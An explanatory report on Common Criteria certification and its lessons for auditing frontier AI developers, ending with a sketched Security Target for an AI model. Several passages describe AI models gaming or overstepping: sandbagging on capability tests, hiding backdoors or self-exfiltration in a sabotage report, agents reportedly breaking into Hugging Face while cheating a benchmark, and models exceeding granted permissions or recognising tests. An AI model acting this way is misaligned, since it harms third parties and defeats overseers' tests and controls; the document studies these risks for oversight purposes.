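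Some evidence is weak even when everyone does the work properly. If an evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows only scrambled data and a closed connection. The router may have rejected the password or closed the connection for another reason, so the verdict depends partly on the evaluator's notes. Patel's remedy is to have the device record why it refused. Similarly, evaluators may be able to trigger a failed self-test only on a specially modified build, so the result is weaker evidence about the router that customers buy.

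The threat list is harder to check against the product. An evaluator can count the algorithms a router accepts, but can't tell from the router's behavior that the author forgot a threat. Patel's taxonomy has no class for this failure because every class had to correspond to a work unit, and no work unit covers missing threats.

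## What happens after the certificate is issued

Even a faultless evaluation goes out of date. After our router passes, the company will release new firmware, administrators will change settings and attackers will learn new methods, but the certificate will still cover only the version and settings that the laboratory tested.

Certificates once had no expiry date. The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), which maintains technical rules for the recognition arrangement, limited their validity from June 2019, normally to five years. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) explains that a certificate is technically valid only at the time it is issued, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. The five years are an administrative period that determines how long the router appears on the list of certified products. CCDB leaves it to the router's users to judge how long it will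 resist attackers.

Settings can go wrong much sooner. If an administrator turns on a feature that the manual said to leave off, the router is immediately out of its evaluated configuration, but the public list doesn't change. Janovsky and colleagues mention that some vendors supply a tool that checks whether a product is still in its certified configuration.

### The choice between a patch and a certificate

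Suppose somebody finds a flaw in our router, which has a European certificate. The dates below are invented, but the order of events follows the European rules.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Certified firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | The certification body certifies version 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 April | A researcher publishes a way past the login | 4.2 |
| 14 April | The company releases version 4.2.1, which fixes the flaw | 4.2 |
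| 5 May | The company submits its analysis of the change | 4.2 |
| 26 May | The certification body decides that the change is major | 4.2 |
| 29 September | The certification body certifies version 4.2.1 | 4.2.1 |

For 24 weeks, the department can run either a certified version with a publicly known vulnerability or a repaired version without a certificate. It should nearly always install the patch. Once the attack is public, it takes little skill or time, so version 4.2 would probably fail if the laboratory tested it again in May. But the department's purchasing rules may require a certified product, and an official who approves version 4.2.1 has to answer for the decision if the patch causes trouble. The Symantec customers who upgraded minutes after installing the certified version also chose an uncertified one, apparently without much hesitation.

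Smaller updates also involve paperwork. CCEVS, the American evaluation scheme, approved maintenance for CertAgent, which issues digital certificates, when it moved from patch level 0.3 to 0.4. The revised administrator's guide is dated 3 January 2025, and a document about the update is dated 7 March, nine weeks later. These dates don't show when customers received the patch.

### Maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment

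The schemes have three procedures for keeping a certificate useful, which they call assurance continuity. The table follows CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021).

| Procedure | What has changed | Who does the work | Does it consider new attacks? | Can the threat list change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | The product or its surroundings, in minor ways | Mostly the vendor | No | Yes, if the SFRs stay the same |
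| Re-evaluation | The product, in a major way | A laboratory | Yes | Yes, but it does not have to |
| Re-assessment | The known attacks, but not the product | The original laboratory | Yes | No |

For maintenance, the company writes an impact analysis report that describes each change and identifies which documents from the original evaluation it affects. The company then updates those documents. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing and publishes a shorter maintenance report. The impact analysis stays private. A laboratory gets involved only if the company has changed how it develops or delivers the product, and the laboratory then examines only those changes.

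Under the 2021 rules, maintenance normally ended two years after certification. CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), the Japanese translation of the revised rules, extends it until the original certificate expires. A router in its fifth year could therefore have new firmware and a current certificate, but a vulnerability analysis from before its first sale. According to the *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* from IPA, the agency that runs the Japanese scheme, approving maintenance does not change the expiry date, so maintenance cannot prolong this situation. IPA also asks vendors to compare each new version with the one originally certified, since many small changes can add up to a large one.

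CCDB leaves open whether a bug fix is minor or major. However, the European Commission's December 2025 amendment lists resolving an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so the most urgent patches may take the slowest route. That route is sensible because a hurried repair to the login code could easily break something else, and the laboratory has already missed one flaw there, but it means the department has to wait longer for the fix.

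Janovsky and colleagues found 25 maintenance updates for products in which somebody had disclosed a vulnerability between certification and the update, and read the public documents. One update changed only the manual, to ensure that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off. Another fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. In several cases, vendors dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the TOE and left their reasons in the private impact analysis. Those reasons may have been good, but customers cannot check them. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing the impact analysis and listing every vulnerability the vendor considered.

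In a re-assessment, the laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product. It searches for new attacks and rescores old ones, including any residual vulnerabilities. The consequences under the international rules depend partly on whether the sponsor, normally the vendor, publishes the result:

| Result | Report published | Report not published |
|---|---|---|
| The product still reaches its AVA_VAN level | The certificate is extended, normally by five years | No change |
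| The product no longer reaches it | The certificate keeps its original expiry date, but the level reached must be made public | The certificate moves to the archive |

A vendor thus loses its certificate for hiding a bad result, but not for publishing one. This is a reasonable incentive to be open, although a buyer who checks only the expiry date will miss the bad result. The larger weakness is that the vendor normally decides whether to ask for a re-assessment, so a vendor that expects a bad result can wait for the certificate to expire.

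### What European certificate holders must do

The EUCC is stricter about failure. If a product fails a re-assessment, the European Commission requires the certification body to withdraw the certificate, though it may issue a new one with a different scope. For our router, the new certificate might leave out remote administration.

According to the text reprinted by Lexaris, the holder can ask for a review if the product has changed, if something else might affect its security, or if the certificate expires within nine months. The same text lets vendors prepare for urgent fixes by having their patch management process assessed as part of the original certification. A later review can then cover patches applied under that process. If our company had done this in February, the certification body would already have known in April how it builds, tests and delivers a fix. That should shorten the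 24 weeks, although the body still couldn't examine a particular fix until it existed.

Patch management is optional, but the European Commission's rules require the certification report to state whether a product has a patch management procedure and the result of its assessment. The report must also describe how the certificate holder manages and discloses vulnerabilities, as far as that information can be public. A department choosing between two routers can therefore compare their patching arrangements before it buys. Over five years, those arrangements may matter more than a small difference in assurance level.

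National authorities sample only a small share of certificates each year, so most of the monitoring falls to the vendor. Janovsky and colleagues note that certification already requires vendors to watch a vulnerability database. They doubt that customers should rely on the vendor alone, which may be reluctant to spread bad news and may not know who bought the product through a reseller. Governments can be slow to find out too. After the ROCA flaw was discovered, an incident memo naming two affected products went to all EU members in June 2017, but the Estonian government learned only in September that its identity cards were affected.

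It is too early to tell how often European certification bodies will withdraw certificates over a vulnerability. The older schemes apparently seldom did. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests they were ended early. The researchers could match only two of them to a published vulnerability. The public records do not give the reasons.

### Whether any of this reopens the threat list

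Suppose our company wrote its own Security Target and left out the threat of a doctored update. A year after certification, criminals start attacking routers this way. A re-assessment cannot add the threat, because CCDB allows no change to the security problem and covers only new or improved attack techniques. The 2024 CCDB revision keeps this rule. Doctored updates would count in the re-assessment only if they violated an SFR that the company had included.

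A re-evaluation can add the threat and a security functional requirement (SFR) for trusted updates, but the company has to propose the change. The laboratory reuses whatever it can from the earlier evaluation, and no rule requires it to check whether the old list of threats is still up to date.

Maintenance might also let the company narrow its security claim without an evaluator's review. CCDB considers a change to the threats, policies, assumptions or objectives likely to be minor if the SFRs stay the same. With the certification body's agreement, the company might therefore add an assumption that administrators obtain updates only over a trusted network, and no evaluator would have to look at it. It could not add a new protection this way, because a new SFR is a major change. A profile with exact conformance prevents such narrowing, since even an editorial change to the objectives or the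 description of the environment then counts as major.

A review of the profile is probably the best opportunity to reopen a threat list. The European Commission lets a certification body review a profile's certificate at the holder's request or "for other justified reasons", and ask a laboratory to re-evaluate the profile. Because European profiles must be complete for their intended use, a laboratory could reasonably ask whether a list written in 2025 is still complete in 2028. But no one has to start a review when a new kind of attack appears.

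The same amendment requires the certification report to describe threats that the product's evaluated functions do not counter, if they are relevant to a potential user. No CEM work unit requires this. To do it properly, a certifier would have to consider threats beyond the vendor's list. But the certifier decides which threats are relevant, and the report, written when the certificate is issued, will not include threats that emerge later.

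### The sec-certs count

The best data on what happens to certified products comes from Janovsky and colleagues, who linked certificates to the National Vulnerability Database, a public US catalogue of known flaws. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. Each database entry lists the affected products by vendor, name and version. Their program matched a certificate to a listed product if the vendors were identical, the main version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. They then assumed that the certified product had all the flaws listed for its match.

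The program matched 684 certificates, or 13 percent, to a product. It found at least one vulnerability for 88 active and 274 archived certificates, and 3,114 vulnerabilities in total. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates and found that 89 percent were correct. The researchers did not measure how many true matches the program missed. They expect there are more vulnerabilities than it found, because many flaws never get an entry and some entries list the affected products badly.

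The main analysis excludes smartcards. The program found only two distinct vulnerabilities in certified smartcards, ROCA and Titan, because the smartcard industry does not report flaws mainly through the database.

The matches can also include flaws outside the TOE. A flaw in our router's cloud dashboard, for example, could count against the router's certificate even though the laboratory never examined the dashboard. Janovsky and colleagues defend this as close to what buyers expect, and give the example of a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed there were no attackers on the local network. However, it is unfair to judge laboratories by flaws that were outside their task.

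They calculated rank correlations to find out whether deeper evaluation went with fewer flaws. These correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative number means that products evaluated at higher levels tended to have fewer or milder flaws. They counted only flaws disclosed while the certificate was valid. The table gives six of their ten results.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
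|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Items under version control (ALC_CMS) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The link with the number of flaws is too weak to be of practical use, and for EAL it was not statistically significant. Janovsky and colleagues call the link with severity strong, although −0.35 is moderate at best. That link could also reflect more careful vendors rather than deeper evaluation.

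The last row, ALC_FLR, covers the vendor's procedures for receiving flaw reports and sending out fixes. Products with higher ALC_FLR levels had slightly more published flaws. Janovsky and colleagues report no positive associations, but they tested only for negative ones. Their p-value of 0.994 for this row means a test in the other direction would have given about 0.006, below their threshold of 0.01. One plausible explanation is that vendors with good procedures for handling flaws also publish more of them. If so, a long list of published flaws can be a sign of a responsible vendor.

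### Six in ten

About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities were public before the product was certified, and 59 percent became public afterwards. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher in the same group at Masaryk University, put the share that became public after certification at roughly six in ten, excluding smartcards, in a November 2026 interview (Zorz, 2026, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*). She attributed the figure to her group's "2024 analysis", so it is probably the same count. She added that a buyer can't tell from a certification document what anyone has found or changed since, or even whether the certificate is still active.

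The figure supports her warning to buyers, but it is weak evidence of how well laboratories work. If a product is on sale for two years before certification and three years after, and researchers find flaws at a steady rate, they will find 60 percent of the flaws after certification, however good the evaluation was. A better laboratory might reduce the total number of flaws, but the share found after certification also depends on how long people keep looking.

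The other 41 percent is also hard to interpret. Some products may have been certified with known flaws. In other cases the vendor may have installed a patch that the version number does not show, the flaw may have been outside the TOE, or the match may be wrong. Janovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the public documents often don't show whether a certified product includes a particular patch.

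Popularity also distorts counts of published flaws. Researchers spend more time attacking an operating system with millions of users than a specialised appliance with a few hundred, so the operating system may have a higher count even if it is better made. If a product has no published flaws, researchers may simply not have looked at it.

The study also has no comparison group of uncertified products. The closest thing to one is a comparison with open-source projects, in which the most common kinds of weakness, such as buffer overflows, were similar, but this doesn't compare the number of flaws per product. A test of whether certification reduces flaws would need to compare certified routers with uncertified ones of similar age, popularity and complexity, and count only flaws in the functions that the evaluation covered.

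## What AI developers' threat documents contain and who checks them

AI developers describe possible harms in two main kinds of document. A safety framework covers all of a company's most advanced models and explains which dangers the company tests for and how it will respond to them. A system card describes the tests and safeguards for one model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also publishes risk reports every few months on the overall danger from its models.

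A framework is a bit like a Common Criteria Protection Profile, and a system card is like a Security Target written to fit it. But the same company writes both, so comparing them won't reveal a danger that the framework leaves out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic write down

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each and sets thresholds for when an AI model becomes dangerous. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) create a known biological or chemical threat.

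The entry has most of what a Common Criteria evaluator would expect in a threat statement. It includes an agent and an adverse action, and the asset is obviously human life. It also describes the attacker's skill, which the network device profile does not.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company identifies "systemic risks", a term from European law, and develops scenarios and threat models for them. It covers severe harm from the development, storage, use or deployment of OpenAI's most advanced models. That seems broad enough to include the theft of a stored model, or damage by a model that only employees can use.

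Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on what risk reports contain, what the company may redact and how outsiders review the reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi lists threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions among the expected contents. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage shows how specific such a report can be. It examined whether a model might work against the company and covered pathways such as hiding backdoors in code or copying itself out of the company's systems.

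Neither company sorts its statements into threats, policies and assumptions, but many of them fit.

| Common Criteria entry | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: agent | A novice or an expert who misuses the model | An insider who steals the model, or the model itself |
| Threat: adverse action | Creating a biological or chemical threat with the model's help | Hiding backdoors in code or copying itself elsewhere |
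| Threat: asset | Thousands of lives, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Described as catastrophic risk |
| Policy | Do not deploy a very capable model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Keep the safeguards of the third safety level (ASL-3) on all models |
| Assumption | No list, but requirements may change if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | No list, but an appendix makes some commitments depend on competitors |

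In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI applied its framework by treating the model as High in biology and chemistry. It did this as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating determined which safeguards the card had to describe.

The attacker in these documents is often a customer. A router's Security Target can include the assumption that administrators mean no harm, but an AI developer can't assume this about millions of users. The people at risk may also have no connection with the product. The Common Criteria leaves buyers to judge the threat list, which is a poor safeguard when the threat is a pandemic that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

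### What the documents leave implicit

A framework's assumptions are harder to find than its threats. OpenAI relies on tests to show whether a model has reached a threshold, which assumes that the model does its best on them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, in a separate group of research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models. But if a model can sandbag, the test results in the three tracked categories become unreliable. A Security Target could not assume that the model is honest, because the model is the TOE, so evaluators would have to test its honesty.

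The required strength of the safeguards is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, objects that the 2025 version requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm without making clear how much assurance is enough. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of the Common Criteria's points table and pass marks, which show how much effort it should take to get past a safeguard.

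OpenAI explains how a danger gets onto its main list, which the Common Criteria does not require. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Readers can dispute these criteria. "Measurable" is the most questionable, since a danger may stay off the main list only because nobody has worked out how to test for it. The research categories partly make up for this by naming some dangers that OpenAI cannot yet measure.

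One of those dangers may have arrived early. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The 2025 framework tracked cybersecurity, but it still classed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, which are also relevant to this incident, as research categories.

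### Europe's common list

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a common threat list. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, but it must still assess harmful manipulation under the code.

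Companies must also look for other risks through a structured process and write scenarios for each one. They report the results for each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office can ask why a report omits a danger, which makes this the strongest check on completeness among the current regimes. But the code has no work units specifying how thoroughly the office must check the reports.

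Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. A company can do without them if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are few, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

The code also has better rules than the Common Criteria for reopening a threat assessment. A company must update its report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must normally do so at least every six months. A serious incident can therefore force the company to reconsider its risks, whereas a Common Criteria re-assessment can't change the threat list.

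### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires such an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

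Law firms disagree about what the auditor has to judge. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of the company's internal controls. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, says the auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. But DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the law, says the audit covers only compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives a similar reading.

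On any of these readings, the auditor mainly compares the company's conduct with the law and with the company's own framework. None of the firms mentions a duty to look for dangers that the framework omits. However, the law defines the catastrophic risks a framework must cover. According to Latham & Watkins, the definition excludes, for example, lawful federal government activity and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. These exclusions narrow the claim much as assumptions do in a Security Target, but a legislature wrote them and they are the same for every company.

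Outsiders should be able to read more about an audit under Illinois's AI safety law than about a Common Criteria evaluation. According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary of the law, a summary of the audit and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

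In September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of these auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, which would rule out an arrangement like SAIC's with Windows 2000. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars individuals only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

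AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, along with any material gaps in evidence or access. The Common Criteria could usefully copy this requirement, because the list would help a reader tell an untested safeguard from one that passed. However, the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

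California's other law, SB 813, requires a state agency to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. The auditors may accept payment from the company they assess, but the amount must not depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to pass a bad product, though an auditor may still hope the company will hire it again.

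An early draft would have given these private bodies much more power. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bodies would have needed a plan for dealing with particular risks, including cyberattacks, malign persuasion and model autonomy, so the certifier would have written part of the threat list instead of the developer. If a certified model had injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This change is sensible, since British banks had already tried to use certificates as evidence against their customers.

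The final law could still lead to a common threat list. The agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, a mix similar to that of the community that writes the network device profile. But the groups' job is to identify standards and help develop procedures, and they don't have to publish a list of threats.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

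The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's threat list, which is part of a single sentence. The list mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Hugging Face attack eleven weeks earlier probably influenced the last item. If so, the accord added a new kind of harm to a shared list far faster than most Protection Profiles could have, but described it much less precisely.

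The outside auditor has to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it never meant to monitor for persuasion, an auditor could correctly report that every control works. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both report a clean audit after very different examinations.

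### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described the first detailed arrangement. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

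Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. A Common Criteria laboratory has no such freedom, because its technical report stays private. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

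Anthropic chooses its evaluators, but it says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to approve the reviewers of risk reports and to request a review. This is a useful check if the trust is willing to turn down a reviewer the company likes. GovAI, a research organisation, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports rely largely on self-reporting, but it was writing about an earlier version of the policy, before METR arrived.

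OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms appear in a post by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company. They will test four claims:

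- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert the company's intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough to be proved wrong, which makes them better evidence than a general promise of safety. They work much like security requirements for one threat, a disloyal model. Apollo can also report which questions it couldn't assess. But it can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo may report that.

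### The same five questions for each regime

| Regime | Who writes the threats? | Does anyone judge completeness? | Who pays? | What can the public read? | What triggers a new review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The company, starting from four fixed risks | Partly, because the AI Office can question omissions | The company | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A material change, and normally every six months for the most capable models |
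| Illinois SB 315 | The company, within the law's definition | No explicit duty | The company | Audit summary and redacted report | The calendar, once a year |
| California SB 813 | Not specified | No duty | The assessed company may pay | The agency's criteria for auditors | Nothing, because audits are voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified | No, but auditors must report what they did not assess | The audited company may pay | The register of auditors | Whatever other law or contract calls for an audit |
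| White House accord | The company, around a few named areas | No | Not specified | No publication duty | Not specified |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic, though METR can report other risks | No stated duty | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits would use their own funds | METR's findings, with redactions | Not specified |
| OpenAI's evaluators | For Apollo, the four claims set the scope | No stated duty | Not specified | Two reports from Apollo, with redactions | Not specified; Apollo's first term is four months |

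Completeness is checked least well, as in the Common Criteria. Teams like METR's, which can talk to engineers and look at incidents without a fixed list of work units, probably have the best chance of finding a missing threat. But another team might notice different things, and nobody outside could tell what either team had overlooked.

### Proposals for levels and independence

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. The lowest involves a time-limited audit of particular systems, while the highest requires continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. This usefully extends the idea behind EALs, which do not rank evaluations by how reliable they would be if the vendor were dishonest. As with EALs, though, a high level would not make up for a threat list that omits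 the main danger.

Other proposals concern the auditors' independence. Reuters reports that METR asked in October for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, would not meet that standard because the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. Tom's Guide also reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly.

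An evaluator that refuses a fee can still depend on the developer in other ways. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI provided that access free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the state senator who wrote SB 813. METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. If such a model missed or misreported something about other models in that family, the investigators might not notice. Independence rules for AI audits may therefore need to cover the auditor's tools as well as its income.

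The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a blueprint for federal rules, posted on OpenAI's website, includes third-party audits and several other requirements without stating the prerequisites they depend on. One of those prerequisites is surely an agreed statement of what the auditor should check. The Common Criteria had catalogues of requirements and a manual of work units before laboratories began issuing verdicts under it. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, whether or not the AI industry has written anything comparable.

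## A Common Criteria style threat document for an AI model

Suppose an AI company wants a laboratory to certify its general-purpose model and writes a Security Target in the Common Criteria format. The model answers questions, writes code and uses tools such as e-mail and a web browser. Customers use the model through the company's interface and never receive a copy. The company and its numbers are invented.

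The company includes in the TOE version 3.2 of the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), the filters that screen requests and answers, the store that holds the weights, and a gateway that every tool request passes through. The operational environment includes the staff, the cloud provider's buildings, the customers' systems, and the computers the company uses to test new models.

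### Seven entries and their chains

- **T.NOVICE_WEAPON.** Someone with basic scientific training, an ordinary account and six months to spend uses the model's help to make a known biological weapon. The asset is the lives of the public.
- **T.WEIGHT_THEFT.** A well-funded criminal group takes over an employee's account and copies the weights. The asset is their secrecy, since a thief could run the copy without the filters.
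- **T.EXCEEDS_AUTHORITY.** While working on a customer's task, the model uses a system, account or permission that the customer has not authorised. The assets are the systems and data of the customer and of third parties.
- **P.ACTION_LOG.** The service records every action the model takes through a tool and keeps the record for a year, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.
- **A.TEST_ISOLATION.** Models under test cannot reach real systems.
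- **A.TRUSTED_STAFF.** Employees who approve access to the weights do not help thieves.
- **A.LIMITED_PERMISSIONS.** Customers give the model only the permissions its task needs.

The third threat fits the format better than one might expect, because Common Criteria includes computer processes among its examples of threat agents.

| Entry | Objective | Testable requirement | Evidence | Where the chain fails |
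|---|---|---|---|---|
| T.NOVICE_WEAPON | The service gives novices no significant help | On harmless stand-in tasks, novices with the service succeed at most 5 percentage points more often than novices with a search engine | A controlled study | The stand-in tasks may not predict real ability |
| T.WEIGHT_THEFT | The store keeps the weights secret | Two people must approve any copy, and at most 10 gigabytes a day can leave the servers | Penetration test and source code review | Two dishonest employees could approve a copy |
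| T.EXCEEDS_AUTHORITY | The model acts only within the customer's permissions | The gateway blocks every tool request outside the customer's list | Tests of each forbidden request | The model can misuse a permitted tool |
| P.ACTION_LOG | The service keeps a full record | Every test action appears in the log | Comparison of the log with the test script | Nobody has to read the log |
| A.TEST_ISOLATION | The test computers are cut off from real systems | None | None | Nobody checks |
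| A.TRUSTED_STAFF | The company vets its staff | None | None | Nobody checks |
| A.LIMITED_PERMISSIONS | Customers restrict permissions | None | None | Nobody checks |

The document satisfies every tracing rule, but each row has a weak point. The row for weight theft is the strongest because it relies on ordinary software. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, a thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day needs 100 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice.

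The study of novices is harder to carry out than the table suggests. With 100 volunteers in each group and a success rate of about 30 percent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, too wide to confirm a 5-point limit. The laboratory would need about 650 volunteers in each group, and the study would still measure performance only on the stand-in tasks.

The isolation assumption failed in 2026, when models that developers were testing reached real systems, including Hugging Face's. An evaluator following the Common Criteria would have taken that assumption as true.

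### Testing behaviour that nobody can list

If a router's Security Target lists twelve combinations of encryption algorithms, an evaluator can try all twelve. A request to our model might consist of 20 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, which allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different requests. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Security of AI-Systems* warns that testers cannot apply software-testing methods directly to an AI system.

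Patel treats this as an open problem for the Common Criteria. A machine-learning component learns its behavior, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them beforehand. He thinks it is unclear what an SFR for even a simple classifier should require, or how to test it in a standard way.

The company could replace the list with a failure rate. Suppose the laboratory makes *n* independent attempts to get forbidden help and none succeeds. The upper 95 percent confidence limit on the true success rate is then the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 failed attempts, the limit is about 0.1 percent. But at that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

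The calculation also assumes that attackers' requests resemble the laboratory's test requests. Determined attackers will look for requests that nobody has tested, so the rate is more useful for comparing two versions of the model than for guaranteeing that an attack will fail.

A refusal can mislead too, just as a router can reject a connection for the wrong reason. When our model declines a dangerous question, its training against such requests may have worked, but it may also have recognised the test or not known the answer. If it did not know the answer, the laboratory would have learned nothing about whether the safeguards would hold, and the next version might know it.

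Patel also points out that the prescribed tests for network devices check requirements one at a time and rarely cover how they interact. That gap is more serious for a model with tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a model that can both read a customer's e-mail and make payments could do harm that neither tool allows alone.

### When the product is also the attacker

In the router example, the attacker was outside the TOE and the defences inside it. Our model is part of the defence against the novice, but it is also the threat agent in T.EXCEEDS_AUTHORITY. If the company countered that threat only by training the model to respect its limits, the protection would depend on the same learned behaviour that caused the concern.

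This is a good reason to put the limits in the gateway, where a laboratory can list the rules and test them. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria allows a "multi-assurance" evaluation, in which evaluators examine different parts of a product to different depths. They could study the gateway's source code closely and assume that the model might send it any request. However, the Security Target must then conform to a matching combination of Protection Profile and add-on modules, which somebody would first have to write for AI services.

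The gateway still cannot always determine whether the model has authority to take an action. It can check that the customer allowed the model to send e-mail to a supplier, but it cannot easily check whether the customer would have approved an e-mail cancelling the contract.

### Fast versions and missing scores

Patel writes that with weekly or daily releases, a months-long evaluation certifies a version that is obsolete before the certificate appears. A cloud service's vendor also runs the only deployment and changes it continuously. This prevents customers from leaving the evaluated configuration by ignoring a manual, as a router's administrator can, but it also lets the vendor move all of them out of it overnight.

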